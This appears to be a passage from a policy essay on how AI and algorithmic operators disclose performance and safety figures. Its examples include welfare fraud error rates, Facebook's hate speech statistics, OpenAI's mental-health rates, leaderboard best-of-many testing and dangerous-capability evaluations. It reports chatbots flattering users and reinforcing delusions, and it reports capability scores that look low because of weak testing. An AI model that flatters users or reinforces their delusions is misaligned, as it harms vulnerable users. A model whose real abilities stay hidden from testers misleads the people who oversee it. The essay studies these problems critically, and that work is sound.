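The identity also doesn't show that the base rates are correct. If the welfare agency has investigated Group B more closely in the past, it will have found a larger share of that group's fraud, and this may explain some of the difference between 1% and 6%. Random audits of both groups would show how much.

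### Why choosing a fairness metric is a public question

The right rate to equalise depends partly on what a flag does to people. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone with a high-risk score a longer penalty. Among people who will not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties equals the extra length of the penalty times the difference in false positive rates. Suppose the welfare agency stops payments for eight weeks whenever the system flags a claim. Honest people would then lose about one day of payments on average in Group A and about six in Group B. These losses would fall entirely on the minority who were wrongly flagged, each of whom would lose eight weeks of payments.

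When a flag brings help, the more serious error is to miss someone who needs it. The hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied selected patients for extra care, so an equal false positive rate would have done little for the sick patients it missed. Recall would have been the more important comparison.

The choice also depends on how bad each kind of error is. In the welfare example, the system catches 1,500 fraudulent claims and flags 3,500 honest ones. Leaving aside investigation costs, using it is better than flagging nobody only if missing a fraudulent claim is at least 2.3 times as bad as wrongly flagging an honest one. For criminal justice, Chouldechova cites estimates of this ratio that run from 2.6 to more than 15. Nobody can calculate the right ratio from the agency's data, because it depends on how much hardship to honest people a society will accept to prevent fraud.

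An operator has no special authority to answer that question, and it may prefer whichever answer makes its system look fair. A legislature could answer it or delegate it to a regulator that has to give public reasons. In either case, the operator should publish the four counts in the first table for each group: fraudulent claims flagged, fraudulent claims not flagged, honest claims flagged, and honest claims not flagged. Any reader could then calculate all of these rates, including those the operator would prefer not to report.

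### Managers' figures or separate ones?

Outsiders designed the error rates above to answer their own questions. O’Reilly, a technology publisher, instead proposes that AI companies regularly disclose the metrics they already use to manage and improve their systems and to prevent misuse. Regulators would later standardise the best of these metrics and make them compulsory, and auditors would check them.

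The argument is partly practical, because companies already have these figures, whereas regulators who don't know how the systems work may demand figures that sound sensible but are useless. Operating metrics also show what a company is trying to achieve. For example, OpenAI's goal of raising ChatGPT's daily users by 5% reveals something about its priorities that no safety test would.

O'Reilly and the economist Ilan Strauss now run the AI Disclosures Project, which has turned this idea into specific requests. *Our Anthropic IPO Christmas Wishlist* (2025), which the project published before Anthropic filed to sell shares, asks for figures on usage, harmful outputs and attempts to bypass safeguards. It also asks what Anthropic optimises its models for during training. Investors should know, for example, if Anthropic trained Claude to encourage longer conversations.

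Anthropic amended its October 2026 filing a week later to add third-quarter results. The amended version reports $33.2 billion of revenue for the first nine months of the year but no token volumes, as Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*. Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that a model processes, and most of Anthropic's usage-based sales are priced by the token. Without token volumes, investors can't calculate revenue or cost per token. Strauss and O'Reilly want all frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to report such figures using a common definition of a token. They compare this with the SEC's rules, which require oil and gas producers to report output, average prices and average production costs using common definitions. Their proposal goes further than disclosing the figures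 managers already use, because a company that counted tokens differently would have to calculate a new figure for outsiders.

The public and regulators need separate measures of outcomes because companies' own metrics can miss harms. O'Reilly cites the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's point that harms to society require a longer view and broader measurement than companies typically undertake. The same can be true of harms to individuals. If OpenAI had published every figure on which it based the launch of its flattering GPT-4o update, the public would have seen mostly good results, because none of the figures measured sycophancy. Publishing how accurately the hospital software predicted costs would not have revealed that it underestimated the needs of Black patients. In both cases, someone had to measure an outcome that the operator was not tracking.

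Outcome measures are often slow and expensive, and it can be hard to tell what caused an outcome. Heavy ChatGPT users, for example, were worse off on average but may have been lonelier to begin with. O'Reilly adds that harms to society are usually difficult to anticipate, so outsiders could easily choose the wrong outcomes to measure. But he also wants companies to design metrics aimed explicitly at good social outcomes and report how far they achieve them. The disagreement is therefore mostly about where to start and how much the public can learn from managers' figures in the meantime.

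### The lesson from accounting

Both sides can find support in accounting. Companies keep management accounts for internal use, in whatever form managers find useful, and publish financial accounts, which follow common rules so that outsiders can compare companies. O'Reilly notes that medieval merchants developed accounting for their own use long before anyone required it, which supports starting with the figures that managers already have. But today's financial accounts also depend on independent bodies that define each figure in detail and auditors who check it, and a company can't publish its management accounts instead.

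One part of US financial reporting does come directly from management. Large companies have to report results for their separate lines of business, called segments. In 1997 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets US accounting rules, decided that companies should divide and measure segments the way their chief operating decision maker does. This is the person or group, often the chief executive, who allocates resources and assesses performance. FASB wanted investors to see a company "through the eyes of management". According to Deloitte's *Management Approach to Segment Reporting*, FASB thought this would help investors predict what managers would do next.

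FASB's reasoning, which appears in *Basis for Conclusions in SFAS 131* (2006), a paper from its international counterpart, the IASB, is similar to O'Reilly's. Management's figures cost little to report because they already exist, and they are likely to be reliable because managers depend on them, whereas figures that a company prepares only for outsiders may rest on arbitrary choices. Some critics replied that companies would become harder to compare, and a few doubted that anyone could verify the numbers. FASB accepted some loss of comparability but required companies to explain how they calculated their segment figures and to reconcile the totals with their main accounts, so that readers can see what explains any difference. Auditors can read internal reports and board minutes to check that the figures came from management.

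The results were mostly good. IBM went from reporting one segment to reporting seven. According to Better Regulation's *Academic research findings*, most studies concluded that the new rule produced more useful information than the old one. But some companies were slow to comply. IAS Plus' *Implementation of a 'management approach' to segment definition* (2001) quotes an SEC official who was concerned that too many companies were not reporting separately on the businesses that their chief decision makers regularly reviewed.

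In 2023 FASB went further, requiring companies to disclose any significant segment expense that they regularly report to the chief decision maker and deduct in calculating the segment's reported profit (Posner, *FASB issues final ASU requiring enhanced disclosure of segment expenses*, 2023). FASB expected most companies to disclose more. Christine Botosan, one of its seven members, voted against the rule. In her dissent, published in FASB's *Improvements to Reportable Segment Disclosures* (2023), she argues that companies could avoid it by changing their internal reports or their choice of profit measure. Suppose a segment has revenue of $100 million, production costs of $40 million, and marketing and research costs of $35 million. If the company reports operating profit of $25 million, the rule covers all of these costs. If it reports gross profit of $60 million instead, the rule no longer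 covers marketing and research. Some of the companies and auditors that FASB consulted acknowledged that internal reports might change in response to the rule.

If the law required an AI company to publish every safety figure in its chief executive's weekly report, the company could likewise hide a bad sycophancy score most easily by leaving it out of the report. The public would not learn the score, and the chief executive would no longer see it either. A disclosure rule for AI should therefore also name some figures that a company must publish whether or not its managers look at them.

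AI disclosure also has a difficulty that segment reporting largely avoids, because the people affected by a system may want very different things from the people who manage it. Investors and managers both care about profit, so the figures managers use show investors much of what they want to know. In a welfare fraud programme, operating metrics can show claimants what the manager is aiming for, but claimants also need to know how many honest people the programme harms, and the manager may never have counted them.

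The duty to reconcile is the part of the accounting model that is most useful for AI. It applies beyond segment reporting. Under the SEC's Regulation G, a public company that publishes its own measure of profit, such as "adjusted earnings", must also give the closest standard measure and show how to get from one to the other. This works because accounting rules define the standard measure. AI has few standard measures yet, so regulators would have to define some, starting with simple counts of people.

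Suppose the welfare agency's managers track "wrongful suspensions", which they define as payments that the agency stopped and later restored in full. They report 900 in the year, and the regulator requires them to reconcile this with the number of honest claims that the system flagged (the breakdown is invented):

| | Claims |
|---|---|
| Wrongful suspensions, as the agency defines them | 900 |
| Honest claims on which the agency delayed payment | 500 |
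| Honest claims on which the claimant had to supply more evidence but received payment on time | 2,100 |
| All honest claims flagged | 3,500 |

The managers keep the measure they find useful, and the public can see how much it leaves out. If the agency adopts a narrower definition of "wrongful suspension" next year, some claims will move from the first row to another, but the total will stay the same.

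## How operators can choose flattering figures, and rules that prevent it

The welfare agency could make its fraud system look good without publishing a single false number. Every figure depends on choices that readers rarely see, and the agency could make each of them in its own favour:

| Choice | What the agency could do |
|---|---|
| Measure | Report accuracy (96%) instead of how often a flag is right (30%) |
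| Denominator | Report the people it wrongly flagged as 3.6% of honest claims instead of 70% of flags |
| Time window | Start the comparison in the month when errors peaked |
| Threshold | Count a suspension as wrongful only if it lasted more than eight weeks |
| Grader | Let the caseworkers who stopped a payment decide whether that was a mistake |
| Comparator | Compare the system with the worst year of the old process |
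| Number of attempts | Test 20 versions of the software and publish only the best score |
| Silence | Publish the money recovered and nothing about appeals |

Some of these choices can be innocent, because somebody has to pick a denominator and a time window. They become a problem when the operator makes them after seeing the results, or publishes only one figure where readers need two.

### Facebook's hate speech figures

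In 2021 Facebook reported that its "proactive rate", the share of removed hate speech that it had found before any user complained, was over 97%. That autumn the public learned of a far lower figure from internal documents obtained by Frances Haugen, a former product manager. Shacknews' *Facebook only moderates 3-5% of hateful content* quotes one of them: "We estimate that we may action as little as 3-5% of hate."

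Both numbers can be right, because they have different denominators. Suppose people put up 1,000 hateful posts. Facebook removes 40, including 39 that its software found before anyone reported them. The proactive rate is 39/40, or 97.5%. The share of hate speech that Facebook removes is 40/1,000, or 4%.

The proactive rate would also make a bad target. Suppose moderators took complaints more seriously and removed another 60 posts that users had reported first. Facebook would then be removing 10% of the hate speech instead of 4%, but its proactive rate would fall from 97.5% to 39%.

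Listeners can easily miss the denominator of a spoken percentage. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), carrying a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that Mark Zuckerberg told Congress in 2020 that Facebook removed 94% of the hate speech it found. Internal researchers estimated that it was removing less than 5% of all hate speech. A listener who missed "it found" would have thought that Facebook removed nearly all hate speech.

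The internal figure also needs careful interpretation. According to Gizmodo, it covers posts that automated systems removed, which had generated 3% to 5% of the views of hate speech. Because it is a share of views, each post counts in proportion to how many times it was viewed.

Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice-president of integrity, replied in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021). He agreed that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and argued that the best measure was prevalence, the share of all content views that are views of hate speech. Prevalence was about 0.05%, or five views in every 10,000, and had dropped by almost half in three quarters. Rosen argued that counting removals misses much of the work, because Facebook can show a post to fewer people when it suspects the post is hateful but isn't sure enough to delete it. Deleting more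 readily, he said, would also remove posts that describe or condemn hate speech. He added that Facebook also used prevalence internally to measure its work.

Prevalence is the better public metric of the two. An operator can estimate it by having people check a random sample of views, which will include hate speech that the software missed. But its denominator is very large. If people viewed 10 billion posts in a day, 0.05% would still be 5 million views of hate speech, and the rate would fall if people viewed more harmless posts and the same amount of hate speech. Prevalence is also an average, so people in a group that attracts abuse may see far more. And the company defines hate speech, so it could lower prevalence by narrowing the definition, without changing what anyone sees. Rosen's numbers are from 2021 and can't show how well Facebook moderates today.

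### OpenAI's mental-health figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that, in a given week, 0.07% of active ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The post gave no counts. The Decoder calculated them from ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, getting 560,000 people for the first group and 1.2 million for each of the others. The groups overlap, so adding the counts would include some people more than once.

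The weekly figure doesn't show how many people this affects in a year. The yearly total must be between 560,000, if the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, and about 29 million, if they were different people each week. Only OpenAI has the records to narrow that range.

OpenAI also wrote the definitions and set the threshold for its detector. It explains that catching a useful share of these conversations means accepting some false alarms. When real cases are this rare, false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose 700 people in a million are in trouble, and the detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 630 people correctly and 999 incorrectly, so a raw count of flags would give a rate of 0.16%, more than twice the true rate of 0.07%. A stricter threshold could give a figure well below the true rate. OpenAI called its rates initial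 estimates that could change materially.

The same post reported how much the October update had reduced bad answers in difficult conversations about mental health. The size of the improvement depends on the grader, the comparator and the set of conversations:

| How OpenAI measured it | Compared with | Reduction in bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from recent real conversations | GPT-5 as of August 2025 | 65% |
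| Clinicians' ratings on hard test cases | GPT-4o | 39% |
| Software grading of more than 1,000 hard test cases | The previous GPT-5 | 89% |

OpenAI gave the last result as a rise from 27% to 92% in answers that complied with its guidelines, which means that failures fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. OpenAI published all three results, including the least impressive, and used the estimates from real conversations in its headline claim. A less open company could have published only the 89% reduction. A different grader would not have settled the matter, since the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

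Three former officials of US consumer protection agencies, writing for Georgetown Law (2025), objected that OpenAI had not explained why it covered psychosis and self-harm but not substance abuse. OpenAI had also not committed to regular updates, and had warned that future measurements might not be comparable with these figures. The former officials called for real-time disclosure of safety data, consistent criteria and measures that continue over the years. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by Santa Clara University, had complained more generally that AI companies are more inclined to "publish materials that reflect positively upon the company".

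OpenAI has published more since then but has not met that demand. In February, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) described new tests based on long simulated conversations but gave no new values for the three rates. In September, the company released a set of test conversations that anyone can use, developed with more than 80 mental health experts. An open test lets outsiders compare models, which is progress, but it can't show how many users are in trouble. The announcement, *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), also mentions that ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users. If the rate were still 0.07%, the count would have grown from 560,000 to over 700,000.

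In October 2026 OpenAI published figures on how teenagers use ChatGPT. Fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that nearly half of teenagers paused or ended the chat within five minutes of a reminder to take a break. OpenAI offered this as a sign that its measures were working. But many chats end within any given five minutes, so the figure means little without a comparison, such as how often teenagers pause or end similar chats when no reminder appears.

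On the same day, the nonprofit Common Sense Media published a test of whether alerts reach parents, which OpenAI's figures did not cover. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and the parents received no alerts. OpenAI replied that linking can take hours to take effect, so most of the tests were probably over before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, as 凤凰网 reports, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations ever triggered an alert. OpenAI could settle the dispute by publishing some of the figures the Youth AI Safety Institute lists as missing, such as how long alerts take to arrive and how often the system fails to send one.

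### The best of 27 attempts

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A model's score depends on how often it wins and against which models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions in private and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

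It is possible to calculate how much this would help a company whose versions were all equally good. Let each score be the true score plus random noise, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. One version has only a 2.3% chance of scoring at least 20 points too high. The chance that none of 27 does so is 0.977 to the power of 27, or about 54%, which leaves a 46% chance that at least one will. On average, the largest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so

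expected best score = true score + 2.0 × 10 = true score + 20.

The company would gain 20 points by luck alone, and should expect to lose all of them in a retest.

Ten points of noise is realistic. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, each with a 95% margin of error of about 20 points. Four other models ranked between the two copies. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Meta's 27 versions also differed in quality, so some of the advantage from picking the best would have been real.

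Running more versions also brings in more data. When the researchers ran three versions instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Separately, they trained a model on Arena data, and its win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks.

The paper acknowledges that several of its researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The paper's simulation of the benefit is also hard to use, because one passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions and another about 50 points from 20. The experiment with two copies of one model is more convincing and doesn't depend on the simulation.

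### Picking the tests and leaving some out

A developer can also choose which benchmarks (standard tests) to mention when it announces a model. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected every benchmark that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one announcement. Developers also described the same benchmark as a test of different abilities, and some changed their own description from one release to the next. Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks work less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices".

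That may be a little harsh. The data include models that make images, sound and video, which need their own tests, and the researchers looked at announcements rather than the longer technical documents that often come with them. But announcements are what most people read, and someone comparing two new models will often find few tests reported for both.

When developers do use the same test, it may be narrow. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) looked at recent releases from several large developers and found that those reporting on bias used the accuracy score from one benchmark, BBQ, either alone or with one other measure. A good BBQ score can't rule out the kind of bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found in hospital software, which came from predicting the wrong outcome.

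A popular measure can also be the wrong one for the reader's decision. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) followed software developers through upgrades to newer models, including Claude Fable 5. The new models scored higher on coding benchmarks, but the developers did not get more work accepted into a project's code. The researchers suspect that developers mostly hand over tasks the older model could already do. If so, the benchmark gains may be real for harder tasks but still a bad reason to pay for an upgrade. According to the study, model releases also don't give confidence intervals for their gains, so readers can't tell whether a small gain is more than chance.

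Missing scores are harder to interpret because outsiders can't tell why a developer left them out. Some developers have stopped reporting MMLU, a general knowledge test, now that several models score above 90%. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) points out that an unreported score is therefore often a deliberate choice and not evidence of poor performance. But a developer may also leave out a test because of its cost or because the result would hurt its position in the market.

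### When a low score is the flattering one

AI companies also test whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. A company that wants to release a model benefits from a low score on these tests, so the temptation is to understate the model's abilities rather than exaggerate them. For example, a model looks safer if it gets only one attempt at each task than if testers run it many times and keep the best result.

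*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives an example from Google DeepMind, which first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research skills, then got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts. Extra attempts can raise a score this much because a model that succeeds on 15% of independent attempts has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in eight. Allowing several attempts is the fairer test if an attacker could keep trying or pick the best of several answers.

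Poor testing can also lower a score. On one set of hacking tests, a Meta model's score rose from 5% to 100% when other researchers repeated the tests with better methods. On some AI research tasks, a model scored 0.21 in Anthropic's testing after scoring 0.51 in testing by METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic said the two scores were not directly comparable. Stein-Perlman acknowledges choosing these examples because they were bad, so they can't show how common the problem is.

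His main complaint is about thresholds. OpenAI reported four biology tests for its o3 model, which did well on the first and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that the model was below its threshold for high risk, without explaining how the scores supported this or what score would have changed that conclusion. One commenter defended high thresholds, arguing that real projects require long memory and continuous learning, while these tests don't. That could be right, but a company that holds this view should state it before running the tests.

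These examples are from 2025, and some practices have since improved. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) praised Anthropic for thoroughly drawing out its models' capabilities. But they told Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable.

A numerical limit is not enough if the company can decide afterwards which models it applies to. In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher, who writes for a group that campaigns on AI companies' promises, adds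 that a later xAI model scored 49%. If the test had 1,000 questions, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points, so a score of 49% would be weak evidence that the model was under the limit.

### Rules that limit the choice

Before measuring anything, an operator should publish all the choices in the table at the start of this section, so that it can't pick flattering definitions after seeing the results: what it will count, out of what total, over what period, who will grade the results and what it will compare them with. Driverless-car companies, for example, should say in advance which human drivers they will compare their cars with. The operator should also state which products a threshold covers and what it will do if a product crosses it. Such a statement would have prevented the dispute between xAI and its critics.

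Operators should publish any rate with the number of people affected and the total number of users. If the share of ChatGPT users showing signs of psychosis or mania fell from 0.07% to 0.056% while weekly users grew from 800 million to a billion, the rate would be a fifth lower but the number of people would still be 560,000. A health service planning for patients would need that number, even though OpenAI could fairly take credit for the lower rate.

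Operators should report every attempt. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish the score of every version a company submits, without letting the company withdraw any, and to limit private testing to perhaps three versions at a time. Under the assumptions used above, the best of three equally good versions would score about 8.5 points too high on average, instead of 20. The limit reduces this error, and publishing every score lets readers correct for the rest. If the scores would reveal too much about unreleased products, the operator could report how many versions it tested and then test the winner again on fresh data. For dangerous abilities, the operator should report the success rate for one attempt and for several.

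Definitions do need to change, and OpenAI has good reason to keep improving its detector. When an operator changes a definition, it should run the old and new versions side by side for perhaps a year. Suppose a company reports that 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis in 2025 and, with a better detector, 0.05% in 2026. If the old detector gives 0.08% for 2026, the problem has probably grown by about 14%, and the apparent fall comes from the new definition. The company could also apply the new detector to a sample of conversations from 2025, if it still has them and users' privacy allows it. Running both versions costs more, but it is worth the expense to be able to tell whether the problem is getting worse.

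Omitted figures need a separate rule. A regulator or an industry body could set a short list of measures and require every operator to either report a result for each one or mark it "not tested" or "withheld" and explain why. Operators could still add any other figures they liked.

None of these rules guarantees a good definition. An operator could announce a useless measure a year in advance, calculate it correctly and report every attempt.

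### Who should choose the definitions

Only operators can produce some figures, such as an estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis. But the people who choose the definition behind a figure also know what will follow from a bad result. Anthropic once promised to pause development if a model reached certain capabilities before the company had safeguards ready. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design that policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but outsiders had no way to check. They have similar difficulty checking the index Anthropic uses to rate its own progress in automating its work.

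Regulators can make every company use the same definition and can demand the underlying records, but they are slower and may fix a poor measure in law. Gallagher cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. In response, Gallagher proposes an expert body like FASB, overseen by a government agency, which seems sensible for measures that need frequent revision. A government also has a conflict of interest when it runs the system itself, as in the welfare example, so the department that uses the software should not decide what counts as an error.

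Outside scorers can compare companies without waiting for a law. For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on six subjects, using 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+ and the French company Mistral came last with an F. Mistral told Axios that the index's approach penalises open models (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). Mistral lets customers download its models, so they decide how to adapt them and which safety controls to add. It also argued that open models are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe.

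Mistral has a point about some of the indicators, such as the one on protecting a model's safeguards from fine-tuning, or further training. Safeguards are much harder to protect once anyone can download the model. But the reviewers also marked Mistral down for having no published safety framework or governance structure, both of which it could publish without closing its models. Z.ai, a Chinese company that also releases open models, got a D-.

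The scorer's choices deserve the same scrutiny as a company's. One of the index's indicators is whether a company took part in the institute's survey, which Mistral did not. Another is whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. Axios notes that several panel members share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition, which makes comparison over time easier, but it also added two, on safety incidents and military use. OpenAI fell from C+ to C in that edition. Readers can't work out what grade it would have received without the new indicators, because each reviewer grades a whole subject and decides how much weight to give each indicator.

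The research group Transluce took a narrower approach that is easier to check. In August 2026 it published a test of how 77 versions of AI models respond to people in a mental health crisis, using more than 50,000 simulated conversations. More than 30 clinical experts helped it define the 14 behaviours it measured. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and two other older models. This is better evidence of progress than any company's report on itself, because one group applied the same definitions to every model. Transluce also released the transcripts, the grading and a template of its agreements with the companies. It still relied on automated graders and on anonymised data from OpenAI and Anthropic about how real people use chatbots.

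People who have been harmed know things that these experts may not think to measure. The Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation, has collected almost 450 accounts of delusions linked to chatbots. Its founder said in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) that only about 5% of these conversations began with someone seeking therapy. In a separate set of interviews with nine people, over half had first used the chatbot for practical work. A test that includes only people asking for emotional support would therefore miss the way many cases begin.

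The people who send in their stories are not a random sample, so the project can't estimate how common such delusions are. Their accounts are most useful for deciding which harms to count. A regulator could list the harms they describe, ask clinicians and statisticians to define each one exactly, and require operators to count them. The people who sent in the accounts could object if a definition leaves out what happened to them.

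## Who should see which figures

A figure is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. People can act on figures in different ways, so regulators and operators divide readers into access tiers, which are groups entitled to see certain figures. The main tiers are the public, people subject to a decision, vetted researchers, evaluators, regulators and legislators.

### What each group can do with a figure

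The welfare agency's software flags 11.2% of honest claimants in Group B and 1.8% in Group A. If the agency publishes these rates, journalists can ask about the gap and voters can turn against the programme, even when every official body has decided not to act. But the public can't check the figures, and may never read them. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the largest online platforms publish risk assessments and outside audits every year. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call these documents legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. Their outlet built a searchable library of the documents, and readers can ask an AI assistant about them.

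A claimant flagged by the software can challenge the decision. The 11.2% figure is little help with that, because it doesn't show whether the agency was wrong about this person. The claimant needs to know that software was involved and which facts counted against them, because they may be the only person who knows that the agency has an old address or has counted the same wages twice.

Vetted researchers, whom an authority has approved to use non-public data, can look for things nobody has counted. For example, with individual claim records, they could find out whether the wrongly flagged people in Group B mostly work irregular hours. Evaluators, outside bodies that examine and report on an operator's system or records, can run the software and question the staff who built it, but neither they nor the researchers can order the agency to change anything.

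A regulator can demand records that an agency would rather withhold. Legislators can ban the agency's software or rewrite the benefit rules that it enforces. They need figures they can discuss openly, because a legislator who has seen a rate only in confidence can't use it to explain a vote.

Publication is therefore a sensible default because it reaches every group at once. If only a regulator has a figure, the regulator can ignore it without anyone noticing. An operator that wants to restrict a figure should have to say what harm publication would do, and should restrict it only as much as needed to prevent that harm.

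### Gaming by the people being scored

Suppose the agency's software treats a change of bank account in the 30 days before a claim as a sign of fraud. If the agency publishes this rule, people planning fraud will wait 31 days. If 600 of the 1,500 fraudulent claims the system now catches escaped this way, recall would fall from 75% to 45%. Precision would also fall, from 30% to about 20%, because the system would still flag the same 3,500 honest claims.

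The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* sets out a distinction made by Eli Talbert, a data scientist who works for the US military. "Audit transparency" gives regulators access to a system's design, training data and outcomes, while "operational transparency" shows the people being scored how the system decides. Operational transparency can help people raise their scores without improving what the scores are meant to measure. As people came to understand credit scoring, an industry grew up to raise scores without making anyone more creditworthy, and website owners did much the same with search rankings. Talbert thinks that many disclosure laws overlook this risk.

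Talbert would keep the decision criteria from the people being scored when three conditions hold: those people have strong incentives to game the system, they can work out how their inputs affect the result, and what the system measures differs from what it is meant to achieve. Regulators, auditors and qualified researchers would still see the details.

But regulators can fail to act, and then somebody else needs enough information to complain. Talbert proposes strengthening the regulators and giving individuals better legal routes to challenge decisions, and argues that publishing the criteria would only shift enforcement to people who aren't accountable for the results. This is a good answer where the regulator is independent and has enough staff, but a weaker one for the welfare agency, which may answer to the same ministers as its regulator.

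Talbert also wants operators to report significant disparities between groups to regulators but not to the public. The three conditions do not support withholding these disparities from the public. Knowing that the software wrongly flags 11.2% of honest people in Group B would not help a fraudster avoid a flag.

People who learn the rules often respond in useful ways. The law professors Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg reserve the word "gaming" for behaviour that gets people a benefit they shouldn't have, such as lying about work experience. An applicant who learns that an employer wants experience with certain software, and takes a course in it, becomes a better candidate. Someone who finds and corrects a mistake in their record makes the decision more accurate. Operators get only part of the benefit from these improvements, so they tend to oppose disclosure more than they should.

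The agency can deal with most gaming by withholding only its exact rules and cutoffs. It can publish its error rates, the kinds of data it uses, and old rules once it has replaced them. Individual decisions are harder to explain safely, because a fraud ring could work out the rules from enough explanations. The agency could tell claimants which facts it relied on, such as "we have two addresses for you", without saying how much each one counted.

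### Trade secrets

A company that spends years developing fraud-detection software has reason to fear that a rival will copy it, and fewer companies will invest if copying is easy. US law gives this concern some weight. *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI* (Yoo, 2024) notes that, according to the Supreme Court, the government owes a company compensation if it passes on trade secrets the company has given it. A law that forced companies to hand over their code for publication could therefore be expensive for the government.

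Keeping code secret deprives the public of less information than withholding descriptions of the training data, test results and monitoring after release. Code won't necessarily reveal that a system relies on a stand-in for race, and Yoo points out that a system that openly uses race may be doing so to correct a bias in its data. Error rates are also more informative than code, and they don't help a rival build anything. Cofone and Strandburg think courts should reject any claim that disclosing them would help competitors.

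An auditor who needs more than error rates can often get the information without learning how the company built the system. *Auditing AI*, by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, compares access to the training data, the training procedure, the untrained model and the finished model. Very different systems can come from the same data or the same procedure, so an auditor needs access to the finished model to see how the system will behave. Disclosing the training procedure reveals the most trade secrets. With "black-box" access to the finished model, an auditor can enter any case and see the result. *Auditing AI* likens this to crash-testing a car without inspecting its parts. It suggests that limiting the number of queries may be appropriate, because someone with unlimited queries could in theory reconstruct the model.

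An auditor with only black-box access can still miss the cause of a problem. To explain why the hospital software underestimated Black patients' needs, an auditor would also have had to know that it predicted cost. Companies should publicly disclose what their software predicts, since this takes only one sentence and a rival would gain hardly anything from it.

### Misuse

Safety tests sometimes produce findings that nobody should publish, such as a prompt that reliably gets a chatbot to help with a biological weapon. Aggregating these findings doesn't help, because the danger is in the details, and delaying publication helps only if the developer can fix the problem first.

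A test score contains no instructions for carrying out an attack. If a model completes 80% of the tasks on a hacking test, an attacker learns little from the figure that they couldn't learn by using the model, but banks and hospitals could use it to prepare their defences. Thieves might use a high score for an unreleased model to decide which model to steal, so a developer could reasonably delay publishing the score until its security was adequate. The developer should publish what it tested, the scores and its thresholds, and give the prompts and transcripts only to evaluators and the responsible authorities.

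Evaluators who see confidential figures must be able to keep them secret. *How we protect confidential information* (2026), by the evaluator METR, describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

### Privacy

Welfare records and chatbot conversations can contain very private information, and removing names may not protect the people in them. Suppose the agency reports that it flagged 12 claims in a village as possible fraud, and a second table shows that 11 of them came from people without a disability. Anyone who knows the village's only disabled claimant can work out that the agency flagged that person's claim.

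The agency can avoid this by leaving out any count below ten, including those that readers could work out by subtraction. Unfortunately, this also hides harm to small groups, such as when the software wrongly flags eight of a town's nine deaf claimants. So that such harm is noticed, the agency could combine several towns or years until the numbers are large enough to publish, and let researchers see the full table in a secure room. Talbert cites the US Census Bureau's research data centres as a working example, where researchers use data in a secure environment that the bureau doesn't release to the public.

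### Helping competitors move faster

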